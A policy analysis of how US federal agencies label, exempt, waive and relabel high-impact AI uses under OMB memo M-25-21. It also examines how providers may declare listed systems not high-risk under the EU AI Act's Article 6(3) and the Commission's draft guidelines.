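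HHS did not mark the scholarship tool as presumed high-impact, so it is not one of the 110. It also did not mark the other tool, *Site Application Analysis*, which would help to evaluate applications from sites that want to employ the programmes' members. Scholarships look like the sort of federal benefit that OMB's list covers, and a first score for an essay can influence who wins one, much as the hiring tool's ranking influenced which applications the recruiter opened. HHS may have a good reason for not applying the presumption, since neither tool is in use yet, but it did not have to give one because it never marked the tools as presumed high-impact.

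The two uses that HHS calls high-impact both check people's identities. One would vet adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children, and the other is part of a system for deciding eligibility at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. HHS lists both as not yet deployed, although according to the second entry, a contractor began using the tool in 2024. Neither is a medical tool, even though Brookings counted 89 health and medical uses in the department's inventory. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the federal inventories, told FedScoop that HHS has a high-impact category "built for them", because OMB's list includes uses that affect human health.

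HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, but its plans suggest that it may have lacked a settled method for judging whether a use is high-impact. In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, issued in September 2025, the department still expected to develop "clear metrics" for that judgment. The plan's section headed "Determinations of Presumed High-Impact AI" covers only waivers, pauses and shutdowns.

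FedScoop counted 13 "additional" HHS entries that the department had presumed high-impact and then cleared. The 13 may or may not include the two refugee-office tools, but either way HHS cleared 87 or 88 percent of the uses it labelled. Without HHS and DHS, the government-wide totals are about 50 determinations and 388 high-impact uses, a removal rate of around 11 percent.

### Relabelling around the April 2026 deadline

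Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or end those uses. An agency that was behind could also meet the deadline without applying the practices, by removing a use from the high-impact category. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of the deployed uses that had it, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a related tool for building assistants, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Since these are general office products, the original label may have been a mistake. The department did not respond to FedScoop, so the timing of the change remains unexplained.

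The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabelled an AI system for managing records. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) was released on 10 February and includes a revised file dated 7 April, four days after the deadline. The agency told FedScoop that it was confirming the status of its uses as part of a routine process. Its one other high-impact use in operation did not yet meet all the requirements.

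Veterans Affairs instead moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, and filled in the safeguard fields for the 90 that remained in operation. Changing a system's status in this way also takes it outside the deadline, but if the tool really is switched off, nobody is exposed to it.

FedScoop named only three relabelled systems, but they show that an agency can change a system's label when the safeguards fall due, and that it need not explain the change in its inventory.

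DHS missed the deadline and published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found a few more downgrades. DHS gave no reason for removing the high-impact label from the traveller identity tool. It also removed the label from a database of visa applicants, on the ground that the database works as an advanced search function. Immigration officers use that database with facial recognition to detect fraud, so a wrong match could do real harm. DHS added the label to one use, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called "Answer Engine". ICE retired two tools it had labelled high-impact, the Hurricane Score and a tool for scoring job applicants' résumés.

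Some pressure to classify high-impact uses better has since come from outside the agencies' AI offices. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for this in September 2026. The agency had identified no high-impact uses.

### Avoidance, honest application or poor records?

Anex-Ries told FedScoop that HHS and DHS appear to use the phrase "a principal basis" as a workaround, and he questioned whether their reading of the definition was faithful or "opportunistic." The scholarship tool is the best evidence for his suspicion, because its described role grew as its label weakened. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was concerned that outsiders cannot check agencies' analyses because agencies don't publish them in full.

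Agencies may also be honestly applying a test that lets many tools through. Wirtschafter called the definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. If so, the fault lies mainly with OMB. This explanation fits DHS fairly well, since the department cleared similar proportions under two administrations and two procedures. It doesn't explain why Veterans Affairs and HHS, which apply the same test and both work in health, ended up at 59 percent and 0.4 percent.

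Poor record-keeping must account for some of that gap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. The Department of Labor published its 2025 inventory without risk levels and added them only in April. Careless labelling should produce errors in both directions, though. Energy's office assistants may have been labelled too strictly, but all four of HHS's changes went towards fewer safeguards.

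The narrow test therefore seems the better explanation for most of DHS's determinations, while avoidance or neglect is more plausible at HHS. The published records do not show what the officials intended.

### What an outsider can check

The reasons agencies publish are short. Anex-Ries complained that HHS's were only two sentences long. Readers can still check them for consistency, as HHS's entries from successive years show.

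An agency can also contradict itself within a single entry. DHS removed ELITE, ICE's Palantir tool, from the high-impact category, saying that it produces only standardised addresses. But the same entry, reproduced in DHS AI Explorer's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers review to decide which to act on. Such leads are more than addresses because they give officers a person to look for.

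Outside reporting offers another check on the official entries. According to Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest*, ICE uses ELITE to identify "targets" and relies on confidence scores, which DHS's entry does not mention. The two accounts may describe different functions of one product, but someone who read only the official entry would not know that they differ.

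The principal-basis test depends on how staff behave, which none of this shows. To judge whether officers make their own decisions, an outsider would need to know how often they reject or correct the software's outputs. OMB did not ask agencies for these figures on its 2025 form, and it does not appear to have published instructions for 2026. DHS writes that officers "review and validate" ELITE's outputs before acting, but it does not state in its entry how many of the addresses they have found to be wrong.

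## Why have US agencies recorded almost no waivers?

When FedScoop checked agencies' inventories in April 2026, it described only one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy had labelled not high-impact. The 2025 inventories show 110 determinations. A determination takes less work than a waiver, which explains only part of the difference. Agencies that fall short of the minimum practices often need more time, which is not a ground for a waiver. Some appear to have kept using their systems without a waiver.

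### What a waiver requires

Under M-25-21, a CAIO may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific AI application, or for one component of it, after finding either that the practice would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights at greater risk, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, if an agency uses AI to detect contaminated food and could finish testing it only by switching it off during an outbreak, the CAIO could reasonably find that the test would do more harm than good. The second ground is harder to interpret because OMB defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical".

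To grant a waiver, the CAIO must consult other relevant officials, assess the risks of the particular system in the setting where staff use it, and put the decision in writing. The CAIO cannot delegate the decision to anyone more junior. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the CAIO must send OMB its scope, justification and supporting evidence, and the agency must publish a summary. The CAIO must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly.

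A CAIO does not need OMB's approval to grant a waiver. OMB also sets no limit on how many practices a CAIO may waive for one system and no maximum length for a waiver, so a waiver can last as long as the CAIO keeps certifying it.

Being late in testing a tool is not a ground for a waiver, and an agency in that position can rarely claim that testing would raise the risks or block critical operations. It could argue instead that switching the tool off would block critical operations, and waive the duty to stop using AI that does not comply. OMB lets CAIOs waive "requirements in this section", which include that duty, but its heading for the power refers only to waivers from minimum practices.

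Agencies may also need few waivers because OMB qualified several of the practices. Agencies must test and review a working system "where feasible", build in a fail-safe "when practicable" and offer appeals "when appropriate". OMB gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, which it could not do if a human had to approve each action. Without the qualifier, an agency would have good reason to seek a waiver for that mechanism.

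An agency can rely on these phrases without a decision by the CAIO or a report to OMB. In July 2026 DHS marked the appeal process for "Answer Engine", the airport screening tool, as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained, which would seem to make an appeal appropriate.

### The exemption for pilots

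An agency can avoid the minimum practices without a waiver if it runs a high-impact use as a pilot. OMB sets four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
- the CAIO has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable

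OMB does not define "limited". The CAIO needs no written risk assessment for a pilot and does not have to report it to OMB within 30 days or publish a justification, so for a short trial, a pilot is much less work than a waiver.

Agencies can also be tempted to call a system a pilot when it is no longer on trial. In July 2026 ICE moved a tool called "License Plate Capture and Analysis" back to the pilot stage. According to FedScoop, the tool had been operational since September 2025, and ICE gave no reason for the change. ICE also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, all of which had been marked "in-progress". ICE may be using the tool on a small scale, but ten months is a long time for a pilot, and drivers can hardly opt out of having their number plates read.

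The Coast Guard had a similar entry for a high-impact tool that looks for people in distress in the water. It listed the tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2024. The Coast Guard has since retired the tool.

### Extensions under the 2024 memo

Agencies that could not feasibly apply the safeguards by 1 December 2024 could ask OMB for more time instead of issuing a waiver. Requests were due by 15 October, according to FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*. The federal government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* records that OMB granted extensions of up to a year for 206 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses. Independent evaluation was among the practices for which agencies most often wanted more time.

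The share of uses that had an extension is uncertain. The same page counts 227 uses under the stricter labels in mid-December 2024, which would put the share at about nine in ten. The later total of 351 gives 59 percent. The government's *AI in Action* reports that by mid-December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with nine in ten needing more time, so the lower share is probably more accurate. Even 59 percent is a large share, though *AI in Action* describes the extensions as granted "in select cases".

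DHS relied less on extensions. Hysen, its chief AI officer at the time, reported that five of its 29 deployed uses under the stricter labels had extensions and none had waivers. Two of the five tools search social media for information about people who already interest border officers. Another scans pedestrians at border facilities for concealed objects. DHS wanted the extra time to get information from vendors about their training data, the accuracy of their models and how to monitor the models.

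Waiting for a vendor's documents is a good reason for an extension but fits neither ground for a waiver. OMB had to approve each extension, but Hysen could have granted a waiver himself, so a wish to avoid outside approval doesn't explain why DHS had no waivers in 2024.

M-25-21 has no extensions for individual uses. It gave all agencies a year to comply, until 3 April 2026, and required them to stop any high-impact use that did not comply by then. An agency still waiting for a vendor on that date could no longer ask for more time.

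### What agencies planned to do

FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined 20 compliance plans agencies had published by autumn 2025. All but three described a process for granting waivers, and none reported an approved waiver. This is limited evidence about agencies' use of waivers, because the plans were due on 30 September 2025, six months before the practices became compulsory, when agencies did not yet need waivers. In its template for the plans, OMB (2025) also asked agencies how they would issue, deny, revoke and track waivers, but not how many they had granted.

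Some of the 17 agencies had little to describe. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote only that it planned to develop a process, and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still writing its AI policy. FedScoop also found no plan for the Justice Department, which has 114 high-impact uses.

Six of the plans show how much the processes differ.

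| Agency | Test for a waiver | Who reviews and decides | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | OMB's minimum requirements; procedure not yet written | Acting CAIO, with the officials who oversee the use | Not specified |
| National Archives | Both of OMB's grounds | CAIO alone | Central tracking, yearly certification, report to OMB, public disclosure |
| Labor | OMB's criteria, with others if needed | CAIO's office | Decision documented by the CAIO's office |
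| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | The office running the system "cannot meet" a practice | AI Governance Board | Entry in the AI inventory, periodic review |
| Homeland Security | Risk assessment of the system and its context | CAIO, with the senior AI official of the DHS agency involved and others | Entry in the AI inventory, yearly re-evaluation |
| Transportation | Impediment to critical operations | CAIO, after review with a safety, rights and security committee | Central database, yearly certification |

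The National Archives has the most complete waiver process, which repeats nearly all of OMB's conditions, but the agency has no high-impact AI (Shakir, 2025, *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*). HHS expected to write its procedure during the following year. Kuppa, in *Department of Labor Compliance Plan*, anticipates no waivers and calls the minimum practices "recommended", although OMB made them mandatory.

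OPM departs furthest from OMB's rules. *Office of Personnel Management AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025) lets an office request a waiver when it cannot meet a practice because of "technical or operational constraints". The office must assess the risks, propose ways to reduce them and, if applicable, give a timeline for full compliance. These terms are closer to the 2024 extension than to either of OMB's grounds for a waiver.

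OPM's board, rather than its CAIO, decides on waiver requests. OMB forbids a CAIO to delegate waivers "down", but this arrangement may not break that rule because OPM's director chairs the board. A board that includes the agency's lawyer and privacy official may examine a request more carefully than one person would. But M-25-21 gives the decision to the CAIO, and it is less clear who is responsible when a board decides.

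Transportation has the most thorough review of the six. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) has the part of the department that wants a waiver file a detailed justification in a database. The chief AI officer reviews it with a committee of specialists in safety, security, privacy and civil rights, then decides. The plan gives only one ground for a waiver, that a required practice would impede critical operations. It therefore omits the waivers that are easiest to defend, those for practices that would make people less safe.

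The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy adds a separate waiver from the department's own rules. A part of the department can apply for one by giving "a compelling business reason", how long the waiver would last and the milestones for achieving compliance. The policy requires the CAIO to justify a refusal but not an approval. This waiver cannot release anyone from OMB's minimum practices. Officials could confuse it with a waiver from those practices, though, and a business reason is much easier to find than an unacceptable impediment to critical operations.

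### The waiver at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos tool searches documents for lessons from past work. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had filled in the safeguard fields in the tool's inventory entry even though it had labelled the tool as not high-impact. In the field for independent review, the department stated that its chief AI officer had waived the practice and reported the waiver to OMB.

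A use that is not high-impact does not need a waiver. The department may have changed the label after granting the waiver, or someone may have picked the wrong answer on the form. FedScoop noted that a few other agencies list a waiver as a possible answer in their inventories but have not used it.

M-25-21 also might not cover the tool. OMB follows a legal definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors for national defence research, such as Los Alamos. But the memo does cover AI used on an agency's behalf.

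Agencies could plausibly struggle with the waived practice. OMB requires someone inside the agency who had no part in developing the system to review its impact assessment, and it doesn't qualify this requirement with "where practicable". A small team with specialised knowledge may have nobody suitable. Independent evaluation was also a common reason for extensions in 2024. But one waiver, for a tool that didn't need it, is poor evidence of how agencies use the power.

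### Did agencies comply?

An agency that had applied every practice by April 2026 would have needed no waivers, and some agencies told FedScoop they had done so. The Department of Veterans Affairs is the most important of them because it has almost half of all high-impact uses. It filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Its updated inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

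Other agencies' inventories show gaps. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to its inventory, it was still developing monitoring protocols and had not completed an independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not meet all the requirements. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses, although it may have considered appeals inappropriate for them.

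The General Services Administration said non-compliance had not forced it to end any AI use. Its inventory doesn't list risk levels, so outsiders cannot tell which uses the practices applied to.

Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop. Justice and DHS together account for 169 high-impact uses, or 38 percent of the total. HHS had promised in its plan to stop any tool that missed the deadline, but it listed both of its high-impact uses as not yet deployed, so it may have had no tools to stop.

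When the deadline passed, a funding lapse had kept DHS partly shut down for several weeks. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year. Most of the practices were older than that, and Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

Compliance is therefore a good explanation for Veterans Affairs and Labor, if their accounts are accurate. It cannot explain why the Environmental Protection Agency had no waiver, because that agency had a deployed system that it knew did not comply.

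### Is a determination simply easier?

For an agency that wants to avoid a safeguard, a determination is the better bargain under M-25-21.

| | Determination | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "An appropriate agency official" | The CAIO, who may not delegate it to a junior |
| What they must find | The use does not meet the definition of high-impact | A practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
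| Written basis | Documentation sent to the CAIO | Written decision based on a risk assessment of the system and its context |
| Report to OMB | On request | Within 30 days, with evidence |
| Renewal | None fixed | Certified every year |
| Public record | Summary and justification | Summary and justification |
| Effect | Removes every minimum practice | Removes only the practices it names |

Suppose an agency has a benefits tool that nobody has independently reviewed. To waive the review, the agency's CAIO must take personal responsibility, explain to OMB why a review would be harmful or unworkable, and recertify the waiver every year. The agency must still apply all the other practices. If a manager instead finds that the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision, the agency can skip all the practices, including the review.

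The record from 2024, however, suggests that paperwork is not the main reason. Under the earlier memo, a determination took nearly as much work as a waiver, yet Hysen made 27 determinations and no waivers at DHS. There was still an incentive to prefer determinations, because they removed more safeguards than waivers did. But Hysen may have believed that the 27 uses were not high-impact, in which case he had no reason to consider a waiver.

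The ease of making a determination also cannot explain why agencies sought no waivers for the 445 uses they left in the high-impact category. Some of those uses were not yet in operation and did not have to comply. For the rest, agencies had to apply the practices, obtain a waiver or stop the use.

### Did agencies carry on without either?

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Since agencies have recorded so few waivers, this could mean that most of them ignored the rules, though there are several reasons to be cautious about the figure.

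An official may have tested a system thoroughly and never filled in the form, so a blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing. The figure also counts a use with one blank the same as a use with nothing filled in. If agencies had completed each of nine fields 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 87 percent of uses would still have had at least one blank. Blanks probably cluster in the entries of careless offices, so the calculation shows only how moderate gaps can produce a high figure.

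Timing also matters because agencies published most of these inventories before the practices became compulsory in April 2026. Veterans Affairs added its safeguard fields only in an update around the deadline, which filled many of the blanks. The department might have done the work earlier without reporting it, or completed it in the few weeks before the update.

Completed fields can also make safeguards look further along than they are, because agencies fill in the fields themselves. ICE answered every question about safeguards for its licence plate tool, but only to say that the work was in progress.

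Individual systems provide better evidence that agencies kept using non-compliant AI without waivers. FedScoop reported neither a waiver nor a shutdown for the Environmental Protection Agency's non-compliant system. NASA's tool, which lacked an independent review, may be a similar case if the agency was already using it. The Department of Energy waived the same review requirement for a Los Alamos tool that did not need the waiver.

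An agency in this position has little reason to seek a waiver. If it does nothing, OMB can ask about compliance in a periodic review, but the memo's only penalty for missing the deadline is that the agency must stop using the AI. To get a waiver, its CAIO must admit in writing that a high-impact system lacks a safeguard, and may have no valid ground for the request. Under the 2024 memo, the same agency could have received more time by admitting that it was late.

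This explanation probably accounts for many of the missing waivers, although only a few cases have enough public detail to test it. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their procedures, and told FedScoop that the waivers could show how risk management "is really going."

DHS is the largest unresolved case. When it finally updated its inventory in July 2026, it filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for its high-impact uses. The updated entry for a translation tool used in immigration interviews showed that ICE had been using it since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July to the systems that had no recorded safeguards at the deadline. DHS did not respond to FedScoop before publication, so it is not known whether the department had switched any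 of them off.

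## When can a company declare a listed system not high-risk in the EU?

A provider can declare a system on the Annex III list not high-risk if the system does one of four limited kinds of task and does not profile people. The provider does not need approval, but it must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how companies use the exemption.

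The general standard in Article 6(3) is that the system does not pose "a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording. A system meets the standard if its provider intends it to do at least one of these things:

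- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

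The EU test, whether a system materially influences a decision, sets a lower threshold than the test for US agencies, whether it is "a principal basis" for the decision. If a recruiter treats a score as one factor among ten, a US agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis for her choice, but an EU provider would struggle to show that it had no material influence.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the general standard of no significant risk involves no separate assessment beyond the four conditions. A system that meets none of them is high-risk however well it performs, so a provider cannot exempt a ranking tool by showing that it is accurate and has been tested for bias. Meeting one condition can exempt a system even though "certain risks might remain". The exemption therefore depends on the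 kind of task, and a provider needs no evidence of how often its system makes mistakes.

### How the exemption entered the law

Under the Commission's original 2021 proposal, every system listed in Annex III was high-risk. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, proposed exempting systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the national authority and give its reasons, and the authority would have three months to object. A provider that launched a misclassified system before the three months were up would risk a fine.

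In September 2023 more than a hundred civil-society organisations asked legislators to return to the Commission's version, arguing that developers should not decide whether the law's main duties applied to them. Negotiators kept the exemption in the final text they agreed that December, but limited it to the four conditions and excluded systems that profile people. They also dropped the notification requirement. A provider now has fewer grounds for claiming the exemption than under Parliament's version, but no authority has to review its claim around the time of launch.

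### What the four conditions cover

Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have adopted one.

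The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act requires national authorities to apply them when re-examining a provider's decision, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk. The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because it sees them as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

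The Act's examples of narrow procedural tasks are turning free text into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The Commission adds a tool that sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for. Its most detailed example is software for a visa office, which may scan each file, convert it to text, put documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. The software would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them by merit, labelled them as more or less useful, or suggested what the officer should do next.

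The US Department of Health and Human Services described its tool for reports about migrant children's safety both as extracting facts from the reports and as recommending which reports staff should read first. If the tool were subject to EU law, extracting facts would count as a procedural task, but recommending a reading order would count as ranking.

A tool counts as improving completed work only if a person has already finished the activity and reached a result. The tool may refine that result but not replace it with a materially different one. The Commission notes that legislators deliberately wrote "improve" and not "review". Polishing a drafted text, linking a decision's conclusions to the evidence, and flagging contradictions in a finished document all qualify. Software that checks an official's decision and proposes a substantially different one does not qualify.

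The Commission writes that an improvement should not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone affected. It is less clear how this applies when a tool leads an official to change a decision. For example, if software flags a contradiction in a decision to refuse a benefit, the official may well then grant it. The tool presumably still qualifies because the official makes the change, but the Commission does not discuss this case.

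A tool that detects decision patterns may have more influence on the outcome. The Act's example is software that spots anomalies in how a teacher grades, which could lead the teacher to change a mark. The Commission sets three limits:

- the person must have completed the assessment first
- the tool may only compare the decision with earlier ones, and may not work out its own criteria from them and propose a new result
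- a person must then review the case properly, looking again at the original evidence as well as at what the tool flagged

A benefits office could rely on the exemption if it used such a tool to find inconsistencies in past eligibility checks, but not if it used the tool to propose outcomes in live cases or to appraise its staff.

Preparatory work has to come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. The Act gives indexing, searching and linking files as examples of preparatory work. The Commission's example is software that shows a benefits officer the relevant law and internal guidance. It qualifies because it gives general information and does not analyse the applicant's case. If it made a recommendation on the case, it would play a decisive role and would not be preparatory.

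Search tools are hard to classify because searching counts as preparatory under the Act, but most search tools rank their results, and the Commission treats ranking as a sign of evaluation. If an officer reads only the first page of results, the ranking determines which evidence she sees. The US Department of Homeland Security removed its high-impact label from a database of visa applicants because it worked as an advanced search function, and an EU provider could try the same argument. The Commission's answer would depend on how close the output is to the final decision and whether that output is a general input or a judgement on the individual case.

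Providers cannot obtain the exemption by adding a human reviewer. In the Commission's view, human involvement affects the classification only in that it can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that it merely improves completed work. This makes sense because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, and if it also made a system not high-risk, a provider could escape all the other duties by complying with that one.

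### When a system profiles people

The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or likely behaviour. The evaluation must involve some prediction or judgement, so the European Commission says that sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs tool is also not profiling if it uses a shipment's route, description and payment method to assess whether the goods break import rules, because it evaluates the goods.

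The profiling rule covers everyone whose data the system evaluates, including the staff who use it. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to check whether its recruiters' decisions depart from earlier patterns. That could meet the condition on decision patterns, but the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it profiles them and the provider cannot use the exemption.

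This rule probably disqualifies more systems than the Commission's narrow reading of the conditions does. Much of Annex III concerns judgements about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan, a university place or a visa, and software that contributes to those judgements usually evaluates personal data. A provider has less room to dispute whether its system does that than whether the system's influence is "material", though it might still argue that its tool evaluates a document and not the person who wrote it.

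### Split systems, agents and disclaimers

A company could try to avoid the high-risk label by splitting a system into parts that each perform a procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission would treat the parts as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not supply outputs that materially influence how someone examines a case.

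The Commission's approach would also resolve Just Security's objection about US border officers who combine the outputs of several systems, if a company has configured those systems to work together. It is less clear whether the approach covers separate products from different companies that only the officer combines.

The draft is inconsistent about AI agents, which carry out a series of linked actions. In one paragraph, the Commission treats an agentic system as a whole where its linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. In a later paragraph, it seems to deny the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever their purpose. On that reading, an agent that only files documents in a visa office would be high-risk because it works with other agents. The first paragraph fits Article 6(3) better, since the article's four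 conditions are about what a system is for, not how its developer built it. The later paragraph also contains an incorrect cross-reference, so the inconsistency may be an editing error that the final version will correct.

Some providers may prefer to argue that their system was never on the list. That depends on the system's intended purpose, which includes what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission warns that a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses with just a sentence in the terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the assistant counts as intended for those uses too.

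A provider that succeeds with this argument does not have to document or register anything under the exemption. OMB's memo creates the same incentive, but under the EU draft, authorities can at least check the provider's disclaimer against its sales material.

### The job-application tool under the EU test

In the hiring example, the software company classifies the tool because it is the provider, while the employer only uses it. Recruitment and selection are on the Annex III list, so the company must either meet the high-risk requirements or show that the exemption applies.

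One version of the tool only copies each applicant's qualifications, past employers and dates into a table, in the order the applications arrived. This turns free text into structured data, which is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. It is probably also preparatory, since it happens before anyone assesses an applicant. The tool processes personal data but does not evaluate applicants, so it does not profile them. The company can therefore declare this version not high-risk.

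Small additions would make the extraction tool high-risk. A column for "years of relevant experience" would require the software to judge which jobs were relevant. A setting that hid weak applications would filter people out. If the company designed the table to feed a separate ranking program, the two would count as one high-risk system.

If the software missed the degrees of 3 percent of the 2,000 applicants, 60 people could lose their chance of an interview for lacking a qualification they have. The company could still declare the tool not high-risk, because copying fields is a narrow procedural task even when the software does it badly.

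The other version scores applicants from 0 to 100 and ranks them, and it meets none of the conditions. The Commission excludes scoring and ranking from narrow procedural tasks. The recruiter has not completed any work that the tool could improve or compare with earlier decisions. The tool evaluates each applicant, so its output is more than preparatory. Using personal data to judge how well someone would do a job is also profiling, so the tool would be high-risk even if it met one of the conditions.

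Lawyers advising employers read the draft similarly. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) notes that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, warns international companies that the Commission presumes some routine workplace tools to be high-risk, including background-check scoring and shift scheduling.

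A US agency using the ranking version might avoid the high-impact label by having officials read all 2,000 applications. In the EU, reading them all would not change the classification, because the provider classifies the tool by its intended purpose before any recruiter uses it. This makes the EU test easier to predict and harder to evade with a procedure that exists only on paper. It also means that the tool's classification is the same however carefully an employer uses it.

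The three-sentence summaries are harder to classify if the company sells them without the scores. The Commission does not mention summaries when it explains the four conditions. Software that only shortens a text changes how information appears, which can be a narrow procedural task. But the tool in the example first compares each application with the job description and picks out the facts that seem relevant, which is close to labelling material "useful" or "less useful". A cautious company would treat these summaries as high-risk.

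The employer can also become responsible for the classification. If it bought the extraction version and modified it to rank applicants, it would change the tool's intended purpose and take on a provider's duties.

### From self-assessment to a fine

Article 6(4) does not specify the form or minimum content of the provider's written assessment. The provider keeps the document and has to send it only to a national authority that requests it. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 49*, the provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database before launch.

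Nothing further happens unless an authority takes an interest. The European Commission's online text of *Article 80* sets out what follows if a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is in fact high-risk:

1. The authority must evaluate the classification, using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
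2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to comply with the Act, and it may set a deadline.
3. If people also use the system outside that country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.
4. If the provider does not comply in time, it faces a fine, and the authority can take provisional measures against the system.

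A provider that misclassified its system by mistake avoids a fine under this procedure if it corrects the error by the deadline. It only has to do the work it should have done before launch, and in the meantime it has sold the system without the safeguards. A provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements faces a fine even if it then complies. To impose that fine, the authority has to establish the provider's purpose, and the main evidence is likely to be the provider's own assessment.

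A national authority would normally supervise the hiring tool, because the software company built it on another firm's model. If the firm that made the model also sold the hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office would usually have exclusive responsibility for supervising it. In July 2026, the legislators extended that responsibility to cases where different companies in the same group make the model and the system.

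The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changed how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain documents. Under the amended Article 77, such a body can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation it needs for its work, and the authority must obtain it from the provider if necessary. An equality body looking into complaints about a hiring tool could use this power to find out why the provider considered the tool not high-risk, but Article 77 does not give rejected applicants the same access.

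The Act lets authorities check exempted systems but sets no minimum number of checks. Article 80 directs them to use the information in the EU database when they check, so the database's contents affect how likely they are to notice a doubtful claim.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement for systems that providers had declared not high-risk, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that posed no significant risk. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request.

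The argument is partly circular, because at the time of registration the provider's own conclusion is usually the only evidence that an exempted system poses no significant risk. Registration lets others find and question that conclusion. An authority's power to request an assessment is also of little use if the authority does not know the system exists.

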